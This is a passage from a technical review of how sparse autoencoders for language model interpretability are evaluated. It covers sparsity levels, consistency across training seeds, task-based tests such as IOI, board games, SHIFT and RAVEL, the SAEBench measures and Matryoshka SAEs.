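The agreement is less exact than in the toy model. For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, the minimum lay somewhere in a long, almost flat stretch above an L0 of 200. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore used the bend in the curve just before the sharp rise instead of the minimum. They recommended c_dec mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low, and as one signal among several where labelled data exist.

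For layer 12 of Gemma, they put the right L0 at about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs whose L0 they could look up had a value below 100, so they concluded that most SAEs in common use are too sparse. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, which covers a few layers of two small models, while the public SAEs come from many models and have different widths. The probing results also support it less than they seem to, because the main classifiers could combine 16 latents. A peak at an L0 of 200 shows that the best 16 latents together carry the most relevant information at that L0, not that any one of them matches a concept.

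Other tests suggest a lower L0. In the absorption experiments on the same Gemma model, first-letter latents had their best F1 at an L0 of 25 to 100, and SAEBench also found that the best L0 depends on the task. Even a single SAE may not have one right value. In layer 12, the projections suggested that some latents were purer at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others were more mixed. BatchTopK applies the same threshold to every latent, so one L0 could be too high for some and too low for others.

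The idea of a true L0 comes from the toy model, in which every feature is either clearly present or absent. An activation in a language model might contain a few strong features and a long tail of weaker ones, with no obvious cutoff for which to count. A commenter on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* asked about nearly unlimited features of declining importance. The reply was that the total number of features should determine an SAE's width, while L0 depends on how many are active at once, a number that is "hopefully" still small.

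The main toy experiments also gave the SAE exactly one latent per feature and kept all features at right angles to each other. SynthSAEBench, a later benchmark, uses larger and more realistic synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso excluded features that aren't straight directions. Their proof covers many more cases than their simulations, but it can't show how many features a real activation contains or how much of the mixing in a real SAE comes from a low L0.

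### Equal scores, different latents

A frontier plot also can't distinguish two SAEs that have the same L0 and similar errors but different latents. Training the same design twice with different random seeds, which set the starting weights, can produce such a pair. If SAEs found a language model's own features, the two runs should produce largely the same latents in a different order.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP layer of Pythia-160m, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity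 of at least 0.7 in each.

The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Letting each latent match its nearest neighbour in the other SAE gave almost the same result, so the strict pairing wasn't responsible for the low figures.

Many of the unshared latents, which Paulo and Belrose called orphans, had clear explanations, though on average they were harder to interpret than the shared ones. This suggests that they were not all noise. One orphan fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words, often in other languages.

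Each run might instead have found a different part of one large set of features, in which case more runs should find most of the unmatched latents again. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no match in any of the other eight. The share fell slowly with each added run, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, though nine runs are too few to establish that limit. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activations, not a list of the features the model uses.

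Earlier results had looked more stable. Braun and colleagues reported that their training runs on GPT-2 small were robust to a change of seed, and Leask and colleagues found close matches for 94% of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of equal width. Those SAEs were narrower and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 training than with TopK, even at similar sparsity, so TopK was less reproducible despite its better tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction. Overlap fell as SAEs became wider and rose with longer training.

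### Should consistency be a criterion?

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that researchers should report consistency between training runs as a standard measure of SAE quality. If latents change with every run, other researchers can't replicate findings about them and must interpret each new SAE from scratch. Steering and unlearning, which act on chosen latents, also assume that those latents are not just products of one particular run.

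Song and colleagues pair the latents of two SAEs the same way Paulo and Belrose do, but report the average absolute cosine similarity of the paired decoder directions, so 1 means identical dictionaries. TopK SAEs trained on language model activations reached 0.80, and Song and colleagues took this as evidence that high consistency is attainable.

That is more agreement than Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% suggests. If 30% of latents matched perfectly and all the others had a similarity below 0.7, the average would be below 0.79. The gap may be partly due to Paulo and Belrose's stricter test, which a latent could fail on its encoder direction alone. Differences between the SAEs may also contribute, since overlap depends on width and length of training. The two papers' findings on SAE designs also differ. Song and colleagues tested SAEs on synthetic data with 16 features in eight dimensions,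 three of them present at a time. Their TopK SAEs scored 0.97 for similarity to the true features, and their ordinary SAEs scored 0.63. Consistency between runs closely tracked this similarity.

The synthetic test gave TopK a large advantage, since its k and width were set to the true values. Song and colleagues supported the result with a theorem from dictionary learning. If two dictionaries both reconstruct a suitable set of inputs perfectly using k latents per input, and neither can produce the same output from two different codes with k active latents, the dictionaries must be the same apart from the order and scale of their latents. The theorem's set has k · C(D, k)² inputs, where D is the width and C(D, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents out of D. For the synthetic test, that is 940,800 inputs, though 50,000 were enough in practice. For an SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 32,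 it is more than 10²⁰⁰. SAEs trained on language models also don't reconstruct perfectly, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will learn the same dictionary.

Consistent features can also be wrong. The mixing in *Sparse but Wrong* follows correlations in the data, which are the same for every seed, so separate runs could make similar mistakes. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as k rose, so a researcher who chose k for the highest consistency might choose a low one, where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would expect the most systematic mixing. A shared seed can also inflate agreement. Google DeepMind used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, and Paulo and Belrose warned that this had probably helped Balagansky and colleagues (2024) match latents between adjacent layers.

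Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) replied to the pessimistic reading in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated, for each latent, the probability that a similar one would reappear in an independent run. Across several models, widths and designs, stable latents carried most of the information that mattered for reconstruction and the model's predictions. Unstable latents had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

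The unstable latents weren't simply noise, however. Some features may occupy a plane or a larger space instead of a single direction. In one run, the latents for a plane might point north and east, and in another, north-east and north-west. No latent in the first run would match one in the second, although both runs had found the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues showed that, on synthetic data with such features, SAEs could reliably recover the space while the individual latents changed from run to run.

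If this explains most orphans, the low overlap is a smaller problem for explaining a model's average behaviour than for naming its concepts one by one. Unstable latents were also found to matter little partly because they rarely fire, which limits how much they can contribute to an average over all text. Such a latent could still be the only one for a rare concept that a researcher needs to detect.

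## What did the first task-based tests of 2024 show?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, but researchers sometimes know what information a model needs for a narrow task. In 2024, several teams used such tasks to check whether an SAE's latents keep different pieces of information separate, so that a person can find or change one without disturbing the rest. The designs with the best trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction mostly did well on these tests too. But some SAEs that were equal on L0 and loss recovered scored differently, and the best L0 varied between tests.

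### Supervised dictionaries

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used a task called indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) had already worked out how the model does this. Some of its attention heads, which move information between tokens, detect the repeated name, and others copy the other name to the output. Three attributes therefore describe each sentence: the answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

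Makelov and colleagues computed a direction for each value of each attribute from 20,000 labelled sentences. The direction for "the answer is Mary" is the average activation over sentences with that answer, minus the average over all sentences. Adding three such directions to the overall average approximates any activation in the heads involved:

activation ≈ average + answer + repeated name + order

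This supervised dictionary shows what a good dictionary could achieve on the task with three active units, so it serves as a reference point for the SAEs' scores. It can't replace an SAE because it needs labels. The team ran three tests on both the supervised dictionary and the SAEs.

Sufficiency and necessity concern the reconstruction as a whole. To test sufficiency, the experimenter replaces the activations with reconstructions and measures how much of GPT-2's preference for "Mary" over "John" remains. This is similar to loss recovered, but on a single task. To test necessity, the experimenter removes the reconstruction and leaves only the SAE's error, added to the average activation. If the reconstruction held everything the model uses for the task, this should reduce the preference as much as mean ablation does. For example, if the gap between the two names' scores is normally 3.3, falls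 to 0.3 under mean ablation, and falls to 0.9 when only the error remains, the necessity score is 1 − (0.9 − 0.3) / (3.3 − 0.3) = 0.8.

Sparse control tests whether editing a few latents can change GPT-2's answer. To change the answer from Mary to Anna, the experimenter also records the activation for the same sentence with Anna in it. A search algorithm then picks at most k latents to remove or add, to bring the edited activation as close as possible to the Anna activation. The edit succeeds if GPT-2 predicts the same next word as it does with the real Anna activation. The algorithm can pick different latents for every sentence, regardless of what they mean.

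To measure interpretability, the team compared the sentences on which each latent fired with properties built from the three attributes, such as "the answer is Mary and comes first" or "the repeated name is one of these ten". Each latent's score was its highest F1 across these properties.

### Interpretable latents that gave little control

With the supervised dictionary, replacing one direction with another gave the intended next word more than 80% of the time. The SAEs, which all used the standard ReLU design and were trained on either IOI sentences or ordinary web text, did worse. With the IOI-trained SAEs, the team could edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer by changing up to six latents. The results for the repeated name were mostly uninformative, because GPT-2 often gave the expected word without any edit.

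With the SAEs trained on web text, an edit often required 32 or more changes to have a noticeable effect, and some of these edits replaced almost the whole reconstruction. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on IOI sentences with the decoder directions frozen at random starting values. These SAEs gave about as much control as the web-text SAEs.

Yet the web-text SAEs had many latents with a high F1. These were similar in kind to the latents of the IOI-trained SAEs and fitted what Wang and colleagues had found about each head. A person inspecting them would have judged the SAEs a success, even though the SAEs offered little control over the task, so interpretability ratings can miss this kind of failure.

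On web text, most of these SAEs recovered between 40% and 90% of the loss, measured against mean ablation, so several would have ranked poorly on the frontier anyway, and the results don't show that it had misjudged them. The team had also not tuned the SAEs much. A follow-up post a few weeks later, *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, 2024), reported a wider search for SAEs that do well on the control test. The best of those trained on IOI sentences came close to matching the supervised features, and a workshop paper on the subject is titled *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*. Much of the original shortfall was therefore due to how the team had trained its SAEs. But researchers usually train SAEs on general text, so success after training on the task's own sentences is weaker evidence about the SAEs people use.

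### Occlusion and over-splitting

Two of the paper's findings about what SAEs learn are relevant to reconstruction error as a measure. Makelov and colleagues called the first one "feature occlusion." One attention head in layer 10 uses both the answer and the repeated name, and removing either changes the gap between the two names' scores by about 0.5. Across a wide range of widths and penalties, IOI-trained SAEs had latents for many individual answers at this site but few for individual repeated names.

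The supervised directions for the answers were slightly longer than those for the repeated names. To test whether length was the cause, the team subtracted a growing fraction of the answer directions from the activations and trained new SAEs. As the answers became weaker, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. Squared error probably explains this. If one feature has a strength of 1.1 and another a strength of 1, leaving out the stronger adds 1.21 to the error and leaving out the weaker adds 1, even if the model depends on them equally. An SAE that can't represent both will keep the stronger one.

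SAEs often over-split the order of the names, dividing an attribute with only two values among ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with the same order. These sets overlapped little and had no visible meaning, even though the SAE could have used those latents for other attributes. SAEs trained from different seeds or on different sentences split the attribute in more similar ways than chance would produce, so random accidents of training don't fully explain the over-splitting.

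Makelov and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model whose activations form two round clouds. An ideal SAE would have one latent per cloud. They showed that an SAE with enough suitably random latents has a lower training loss than the ideal one, for any L1 penalty and even with unlimited data. The extra latents presumably reconstruct some of the random scatter within each cloud. As with absorption, an SAE with worse latents can have a lower loss, but here the concept has no special cases for the latents to represent.

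### Which L0 is best?

Gao and colleagues compared their GPT-2 small SAEs on several new measures, including one-latent probes for 61 labelled concepts. TopK SAEs generally did better than ReLU SAEs on these probes, and both did much better than individual entries of the activation vector. In SAEs trained on GPT-4, the probe score improved throughout training, although training uses no labels. These results agree with those on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier, where TopK and longer training also do better, but Gao and colleagues called the probe measure quite noisy.

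A second measure was how well a simple rule predicts a latent's firing. Earlier automated ratings had mainly rewarded explanations that covered all of a latent's firings, even if they were too broad. For example, one unit fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation that it fires on every "stop" earned a high score. To catch such errors, Gao and colleagues measured both precision and recall. They used an automatic method called Neuron to Graph, which builds a rule in three steps:

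1. It takes a text on which the latent fires and finds the shortest ending that still makes the latent fire at half strength or more.
2. It replaces each token in that ending with padding, and if the latent still fires, the token becomes a wildcard.
3. It combines the patterns from up to 16 texts into one rule.

At the same width and similar L0, the rules for TopK latents had more than 1.5 times the recall and more than 0.9 times the precision of the rules for ReLU latents. TopK sets weak activations to zero, which probably removes many firings that don't fit the pattern.

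The last measure, ablation sparsity, rests on the idea that a natural feature should affect only a few of the model's predictions. The experimenter ablates one latent and records the change in the score of every word in the vocabulary, at that token and the ones after it. If these N changes are c₁, c₂ and so on, the share of predictions affected is

(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)² / (N · (c₁² + c₂² + …))

If a latent changes m of the N scores by equal amounts and does not change the rest, the measure equals m/N. It was 10% to 14% for GPT-2 latents and 60% for single entries of the activation vector.

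The measures agreed about width but not about L0:

| Measure | Wider SAE | Higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss with reconstructions | better | better |
| One-latent probes | generally better | better, then worse |
| Token-pattern rules | better | worse |
| Ablation sparsity | generally better | better, then worse |

Both reversals appeared at an L0 of 512, close to GPT-2's 768 dimensions, where the latents fire very often. At lower L0s, the best choice depends on whether the user wants latents that match labelled concepts or latents that are easy to explain. A frontier plot doesn't show which L0 is best, because along the frontier each gain in reconstruction comes with a higher L0.

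Gao and colleagues also combined explanation and reconstruction in one measure. They predicted each latent's activation from its rule, decoded the predictions and put the result into GPT-2. A lower L0 gave GPT-2 a lower loss in this test because the rules fitted sparser latents better, whereas a higher L0 lowers the loss when the real activations are used. The rules capture only simple token patterns, so a latent for sarcasm, for instance, would have a poor rule even if it fired only on sarcasm. The result could therefore be partly a product of the method.

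None of these measures was built to detect absorption, which Chanin and colleagues later found to be more common in wider SAEs. The finding that wider SAEs are better therefore depends partly on which faults the measures can detect.

### Chess and Othello

A board game offers many more known concepts than a sentence about two people. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two small language models trained to predict moves, one on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. The models receive only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that their activations contain the position of every piece. For each model, the team trained more than 500 SAEs on the residual stream after the sixth layer.

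The chess measures use 768 properties, one for each type of piece on each square, such as "there is a knight on f3". They also use a smaller set about strategy. The Othello measures use 128 properties. Coverage treats each latent as a yes-or-no detector that is on when its activation exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum. The coverage score is the highest F1 that any latent achieves for each property, averaged over all properties. An SAE scores 1 if it has a perfect detector for every property.

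Board reconstruction evaluates latents in combination. The experimenter uses 1,000 games to list the latents that detect each property with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, a property counts as present if any latent on its list fires, and the score is the F1 of the resulting board.

Coverage and board reconstruction treat composite latents differently. Suppose a latent fires only when White has a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3, and the knight is on f3 in four times as many positions. As a detector for the knight, the latent has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. But it helps board reconstruction whenever it fires. The best chess SAEs reached 0.85 on board reconstruction and 0.48 on coverage, and Karvonen and colleagues attributed the gap to latents for such configurations. In Othello, the best scores were 0.95 and 0.52. Linear probes reached at least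 0.98 on every measure in both games, so the SAEs had missed or blurred information that the activations contained.

SAEs trained on a model with random weights scored at most 0.27 on coverage and 0.08 on board reconstruction. This comparison is useful because later work found that automated interpretability scores often failed to separate trained models from random ones. It is a weaker check for some of the strategic properties, because the list of moves partly reveals them. For "the player to move has a queen", the best coverage was 0.96 with the trained model and 0.93 with the random one. The tests also excluded pieces on their starting squares, because otherwise an SAE on the first layer, which holds almost no information about the board, could score 0.52 by using how far the game had progressed.

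### Where the board scores peak

Both measures were highest near the elbow of the plot of L0 against loss recovered, where the SAE reconstructs well with few latents and adding more helps little. The team also found the latents there easiest to understand when inspecting them by hand. This is good evidence for using the plot to choose the sparsity of a given SAE design, at least in these two games.

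The frontier between L0 and loss recovered was less informative about width. SAEs with 4,096 and 8,192 latents had about the same values on both metrics, but the wider ones had higher coverage and board reconstruction.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the measures to test a new training method, p-annealing. It replaces the L1 penalty with

λ · (f₁(x)ᵖ + f₂(x)ᵖ + … )

where p starts at 1, which gives the ordinary L1 penalty, and falls to 0.2 by the end of training. As p approaches 0, every active latent costs the same regardless of strength, so the penalty approaches L0. For example, a latent firing at 4 costs 16 times as much as one firing at 0.25 when p is 1, but only 1.7 times as much when p is 0.2. Strong latents therefore come under less pressure to shrink. In early experiments, training with a low p from the start tended to get stuck in poor solutions, so the method lowers it gradually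 and adjusts λ to keep the overall penalty steady.

Ordinary SAEs trained with p-annealing did better than those trained with a constant L1 penalty on both the frontier and coverage. In chess, Gated SAEs had higher loss recovered than SAEs with p-annealing, so the frontier would have ranked them higher, but the two had similar coverage of the known concepts. Each pass through a Gated SAE also takes 50% more computation.

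### Removing an unwanted cue

A classifier can learn the wrong property if two properties always occur together in its training data. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAE latents could help a person correct this. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia-70m's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted the label perfectly, so the classifier could fit the data equally well by learning gender or profession.

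Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much ablating each latent would change the classifier's predictions, and keep the latents with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data.

The first step found 67 latents. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, such as latents that promote words associated with women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

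| Classifier | Correct on profession | Agrees with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| After ablating 55 neurons | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A value of 50% in the middle column means no reliance on gender, and the last column gives accuracy on profession for the lowest-scoring of the four groups. SHIFT with retraining nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using that data. Removing neurons helped much less, even though the team had the advantage of choosing them with labels from the balanced data. People couldn't have chosen these neurons by inspection, because almost none were interpretable.

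This is direct evidence that SAE latents can be useful, but it doesn't show whether the frontier ranks SAEs correctly, because Marks and colleagues used only one set of SAEs with the standard design. Those SAEs left 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained, so SHIFT worked despite imperfect reconstruction. SHIFT also doesn't need one latent per concept, because a person can ablate every latent that seems related to gender. SAEBench later turned the procedure into a score for comparing SAEs.

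### Changing a city's country but not its continent

RAVEL, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether a method can separate related facts. Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) applied it to four public SAEs in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, using 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 small could correctly name. If some latents encode a city's country, giving those latents the values they have for Tokyo should make the model place Paris in Japan. When the prompt is about the continent, the model should still answer Europe.

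For each SAE, Chaudhary and Geiger trained a mask that selects which latents to swap. The score is the average of two accuracies, one for changing the targeted fact and one for preserving the other. They applied the same procedure to individual neurons as a baseline. Their upper reference was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions for country and continent from labelled examples. The table shows the scores for changing the country, along with each SAE's squared error on the city's activation.

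| Units | Error, layer 1 | Score, layer 1 | Error, layer 5 | Score, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TopK SAE | 152 | 73 | 644 | 70 |
| Standard ReLU SAE | 551 | 43 | 937 | 64 |
| End-to-end SAE | 2,245 | 54 | 2,353 | 44 |
| End-to-end SAE, also matching later layers | 2,130 | 59 | 2,383 | 44 |
| Neurons | 0 | 71 | 0 | 73 |
| DAS | 0 | 94 | 0 | 94 |

The TopK SAE had the lowest error and the best score of the four, as expected from the frontier, but it only matched the neurons, which were a weak baseline. In layer 1, the mask swapped 89% of the neurons, which is close to copying Tokyo's whole activation. This changed the country in 96% of cases but preserved the continent in only 46%. The TopK SAE's results were almost the same, at 95% and 51%. DAS scored above 90% on both, so the activations did contain separate directions for the two facts.

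Reconstruction error (MSE) was a poor guide to the ranking below first place. In layer 1, the standard SAE had about a quarter of the end-to-end SAEs' error but scored lower. This isn't a fair test of MSE, however, because Braun and colleagues had trained the end-to-end SAEs to preserve the model's output, not to reconstruct activations.

The end-to-end SAEs' results don't clearly support that training goal either. When their reconstructions replaced the activations in layer 5, GPT-2 kept 83% or 84% of its correct answers on one set of prompts, compared with 77% for the standard SAE. On the other set, it kept 76% and 61% with the end-to-end SAEs and 86% with the standard SAE.

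The four SAEs came from different teams and differed in more than design, so the results can't isolate the effect of TopK. The test also covers only one pair of facts, and the same cities appeared in both the mask-training data and the test data. Chaudhary and Geiger chose this easier setup to give the SAEs the best chance of success.

### Anthropic's prediction tests

Anthropic's August 2024 tests, in which Claude 3 Haiku matched texts to latents, covered a broader range of concepts. The team had found that a latent for flowers might fire on a description of one flower but not another. To measure how common this was, it used a list of about a hundred concepts, from photosynthesis to sham elections. For each concept, a language model wrote two sentences as similar as possible except that only one involved the concept. One of the tests used these pairs as its texts.

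Anthropic compared six SAE designs, each with about 260,000 latents, on a medium-sized model. The newer designs did better than the ordinary SAE on the tests, as they had on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier, but the tests couldn't reliably distinguish the newer designs from one another. Small gaps on a frontier plot between designs such as Gated and TopK therefore didn't correspond to clear differences in how predictable their latents were. Anthropic concluded that ease of use, or how well a design scales, might matter more in choosing between the newer designs.

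### Concepts chosen in advance

Most of these tests are limited because researchers choose the concepts. As with k-sparse probing, an SAE gets no credit for real features outside the chosen set, and it may even lose credit for dividing the activations in an equally valid but unfamiliar way. Makelov and colleagues noted this risk.

They replied that they had accepted their three attributes only after checking that directions for them could reconstruct and control GPT-2's computation, so the attributes were not just labels that people find convenient. They had also tried other sets of attributes, which did no better. Their second reply was that their control test lets an SAE use any latents, as long as a few are enough to change the attribute. They added that people want to control a model through concepts they understand, so an SAE that makes this difficult is less useful even if its latents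 are faithful to the model.

The DAS results for RAVEL and the linear probes for the board games support a similar reply, because both show that the information was present in a form that SAE latents could have represented. But Karvonen and colleagues conceded that their measures reflect researchers' preconceptions. This matters for the strategic properties, some of which even the probes detected poorly. The probe for forks had an F1 of only 0.68. The best SAE's coverage of forks, 0.38, may therefore be low because the chess model doesn't represent forks as a single direction, rather than because the SAE missed one.

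SHIFT avoids part of the problem because nobody has to name the unwanted cue in advance. A person inspects the latents that affect the classifier and can notice a cue they hadn't expected. But they still have to recognise it, and in the published test, Marks and colleagues knew the cue was gender. Gao and colleagues' rules and ablation measure don't require a list of concepts, but they rest on the assumption that good latents follow simple token patterns or affect few predictions.

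These replies are strongest when an SAE fails to separate information that the model demonstrably uses, as with country and continent, and weaker when the complaint is that it divides a concept too finely. Makelov and colleagues accepted this about their own finding of over-splitting. They acknowledged that the order of two names, which a person sees as a single attribute, might not belong to the best sparse description of GPT-2's activations.

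## What did SAEBench find when it set the frontier beside other measures?

The tests of 2024 mostly covered one or two tasks each, and some compared SAEs that different teams had trained differently. *SAEBench* applied eight measures to more than 200 SAEs that share training data and differ only in design, width, sparsity and the model they were trained on. Its team, which included researchers behind several of the earlier tests, released a first version in December 2024 and a paper in March 2025. The paper's main finding was that a design with a slightly worse frontier did best on most of the other measures.

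### The suite

The team trained seven designs: the standard ReLU SAE, p-annealing, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and the newer Matryoshka. Each came in three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six levels of sparsity, for one layer near the middle of Gemma 2 2B and one in Pythia-160M. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), which reused the whole collection, counts 252 SAEs. The team trained them all on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. The target values of L0 ran from 20 to 640, but L0 can't be set exactly in designs with a sparsity penalty, so the actual values range from about 20 to 1,000.

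| Measure | What earns a good score |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Reconstructions preserve the model's predictions |
| Automated interpretability | A written description of a latent predicts where it fires |
| k-sparse probing | One latent, or a few, can detect a labelled concept |
| Feature absorption | General latents also fire on special cases |
| RAVEL | Swapping latents changes one fact and leaves related facts alone |
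| Unlearning | Suppressing a few latents removes knowledge of one subject only |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Ablating a few latents rids a classifier of an unwanted cue |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Ablating one concept's latents harms only that concept's classifier |

Plotting the first measure against L0 gives the usual frontier. Running all eight measures on one SAE takes a little under two hours on a consumer graphics card, plus a setup that later runs can reuse.

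In SAEBench's automated interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini describes a latent and then uses the description to judge which of 14 texts activate it. Ten of the texts are random, and a typical latent activates on almost none of those. A judge that always answered "no" would therefore be right about 71% of the time, so a score of 0.75 is only slightly better than that baseline.

### Spurious correlation removal

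SCR automates SHIFT, in which a person debiased a profession classifier by ablating latents that seemed related to gender. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, introduced both SCR and TPP. With professors and nurses, SCR works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on biographies of male professors and female nurses only. It learns a mixture of profession and gender.
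2. Train a second probe to detect gender, and use it to rank the SAE's latents.
3. Ablate the top n latents in the ranking. The main results use n = 20, about as many as a person could inspect.
4. Test the first probe's accuracy on profession with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

The ranking in step 2 uses the size of

(d · P) × (average activation on women's biographies − average activation on men's)

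where d is the latent's decoder direction and P is the gender probe's weight vector. A latent that fires equally on both groups gets zero, even if its direction closely resembles gender.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased probe − accuracy before)

Suppose the biased probe gets 60% right before the ablation and 74% after it, while a probe trained directly on profession gets 95%. The score is (74 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 0.4. If the 20 latents also carried information about profession, the biased probe's accuracy might instead drop to 53%, for a score of −0.2.

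An SAE scores high only if the 20 latents hold most of the information about gender and little about profession. Zeroing latents tests the first condition more strictly than steering does, because pushing hard on a few latents can change a model's output even when many others carry the same concept. The procedure also adds the SAE's reconstruction error back to the edited activation, so the SAE isn't penalized for distorting the activation. But any gender information the SAE failed to capture stays in that error, and ablation doesn't remove it.

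Karvonen and colleagues first replaced SHIFT's human judge with a language model, which filtered the selected latents by reading what each one responded to. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81, so *SAEBench* drops the filter. It uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted cue, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, where the unwanted cue is whether the review is positive.

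### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels that can occur in every combination, which few datasets offer. TPP works with any set of texts sorted into classes. The experimenter trains one probe per class, for example to recognise biographies of accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. They then ablate the latents that contribute most to the dentist probe, measure how much each of the five probes' accuracy falls, and repeat this for the other classes.

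TPP = average fall for the targeted class − average fall for the other classes

If ablating the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy from 95% to 65% and that of the other four probes by 4 percentage points each, the result for dentists is 0.30 − 0.04 = 0.26. An SAE with a single latent for "professional person" would score badly, because ablating it would lower the accuracy of all five probes. An SAE that spread "dentist" over 200 latents would also score badly, because ablating 20 of them would barely lower the accuracy of any probe.

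In experiments on SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70m, Karvonen and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs clearly beat standard ones on both measures. They also warned that any choice of n is somewhat arbitrary, because nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should use for a concept.

### Absorption and unlearning

The original absorption rate relied on ablation, which fails in later layers, and missed partial absorption. *SAEBench* uses the direction of the first-letter probe instead. For each word, it adds up how much of that direction the letter's main latents contribute and how much other latents contribute. If the main latents supply less than the activation contains, the word's score is

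others / (others + main)

Suppose that on "short" the "starts with S" latent fires weakly and contributes 1, while the "short" latent contributes 3. The score for that word is 0.75. The old measure would have recorded no absorption because the main latent still fired. The overall score is the average over all words whose first letter the probe recognises. The published settings count every other latent with a positive contribution, however small, so the score may include latents that overlap with the letter direction by accident.

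The unlearning test comes from *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024). The goal is to make a model fail multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology without forgetting anything else. The experimenter selects 10 or 20 latents that fire often on biology texts and rarely on Wikipedia, and sets them to a negative value whenever they fire. Farrell and colleagues had found that setting them to zero was ineffective. An SAE's score depends on the model's lowest biology accuracy while its accuracy on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, stays at 99% or higher.

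### The Matryoshka SAE

The Matryoshka SAE is named after Russian nesting dolls. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* divides the dictionary into nested groups and trains all of them at once. In the main version for Gemma 2 2B, the groups contain the first 2,048 latents, the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. The training loss adds up their errors:

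loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the first group alone, and x̂₅ is the reconstruction from the whole dictionary. The encoder runs once and selects active latents with the BatchTopK rule; it doesn't select again for each smaller group. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct every activation as well as they can without the later ones, which favours concepts that apply to many inputs. Later latents can add details.

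This discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is in the first group and the "short" latent is in the last, and their features are orthogonal and have length one. If the S latent fires on "short", the first four groups each miss only the "short" feature, so each has a squared error of 1. If the "short" latent has absorbed the S feature, the first four groups miss both features, so each has a squared error of 2. The full dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly in both cases. Absorption therefore adds 4 to the reconstruction loss on this word, but would add nothing in an ordinary SAE.

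The nested loss doesn't fully protect against absorption, because absorption still frees an active latent, which can reduce the error elsewhere. If the general and specific latents fall into the same group, the loss doesn't penalise absorption at all.

On synthetic data with a hierarchy of features, a Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features with only small errors, while an ordinary SAE had the usual gaps, where a latent fails to fire on some examples of its feature. In a four-layer model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the latent for female words no longer fired on "Lily", because a new latent for that name fired instead. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had an intact latent for female words as well as separate ones for Lily and Sue.

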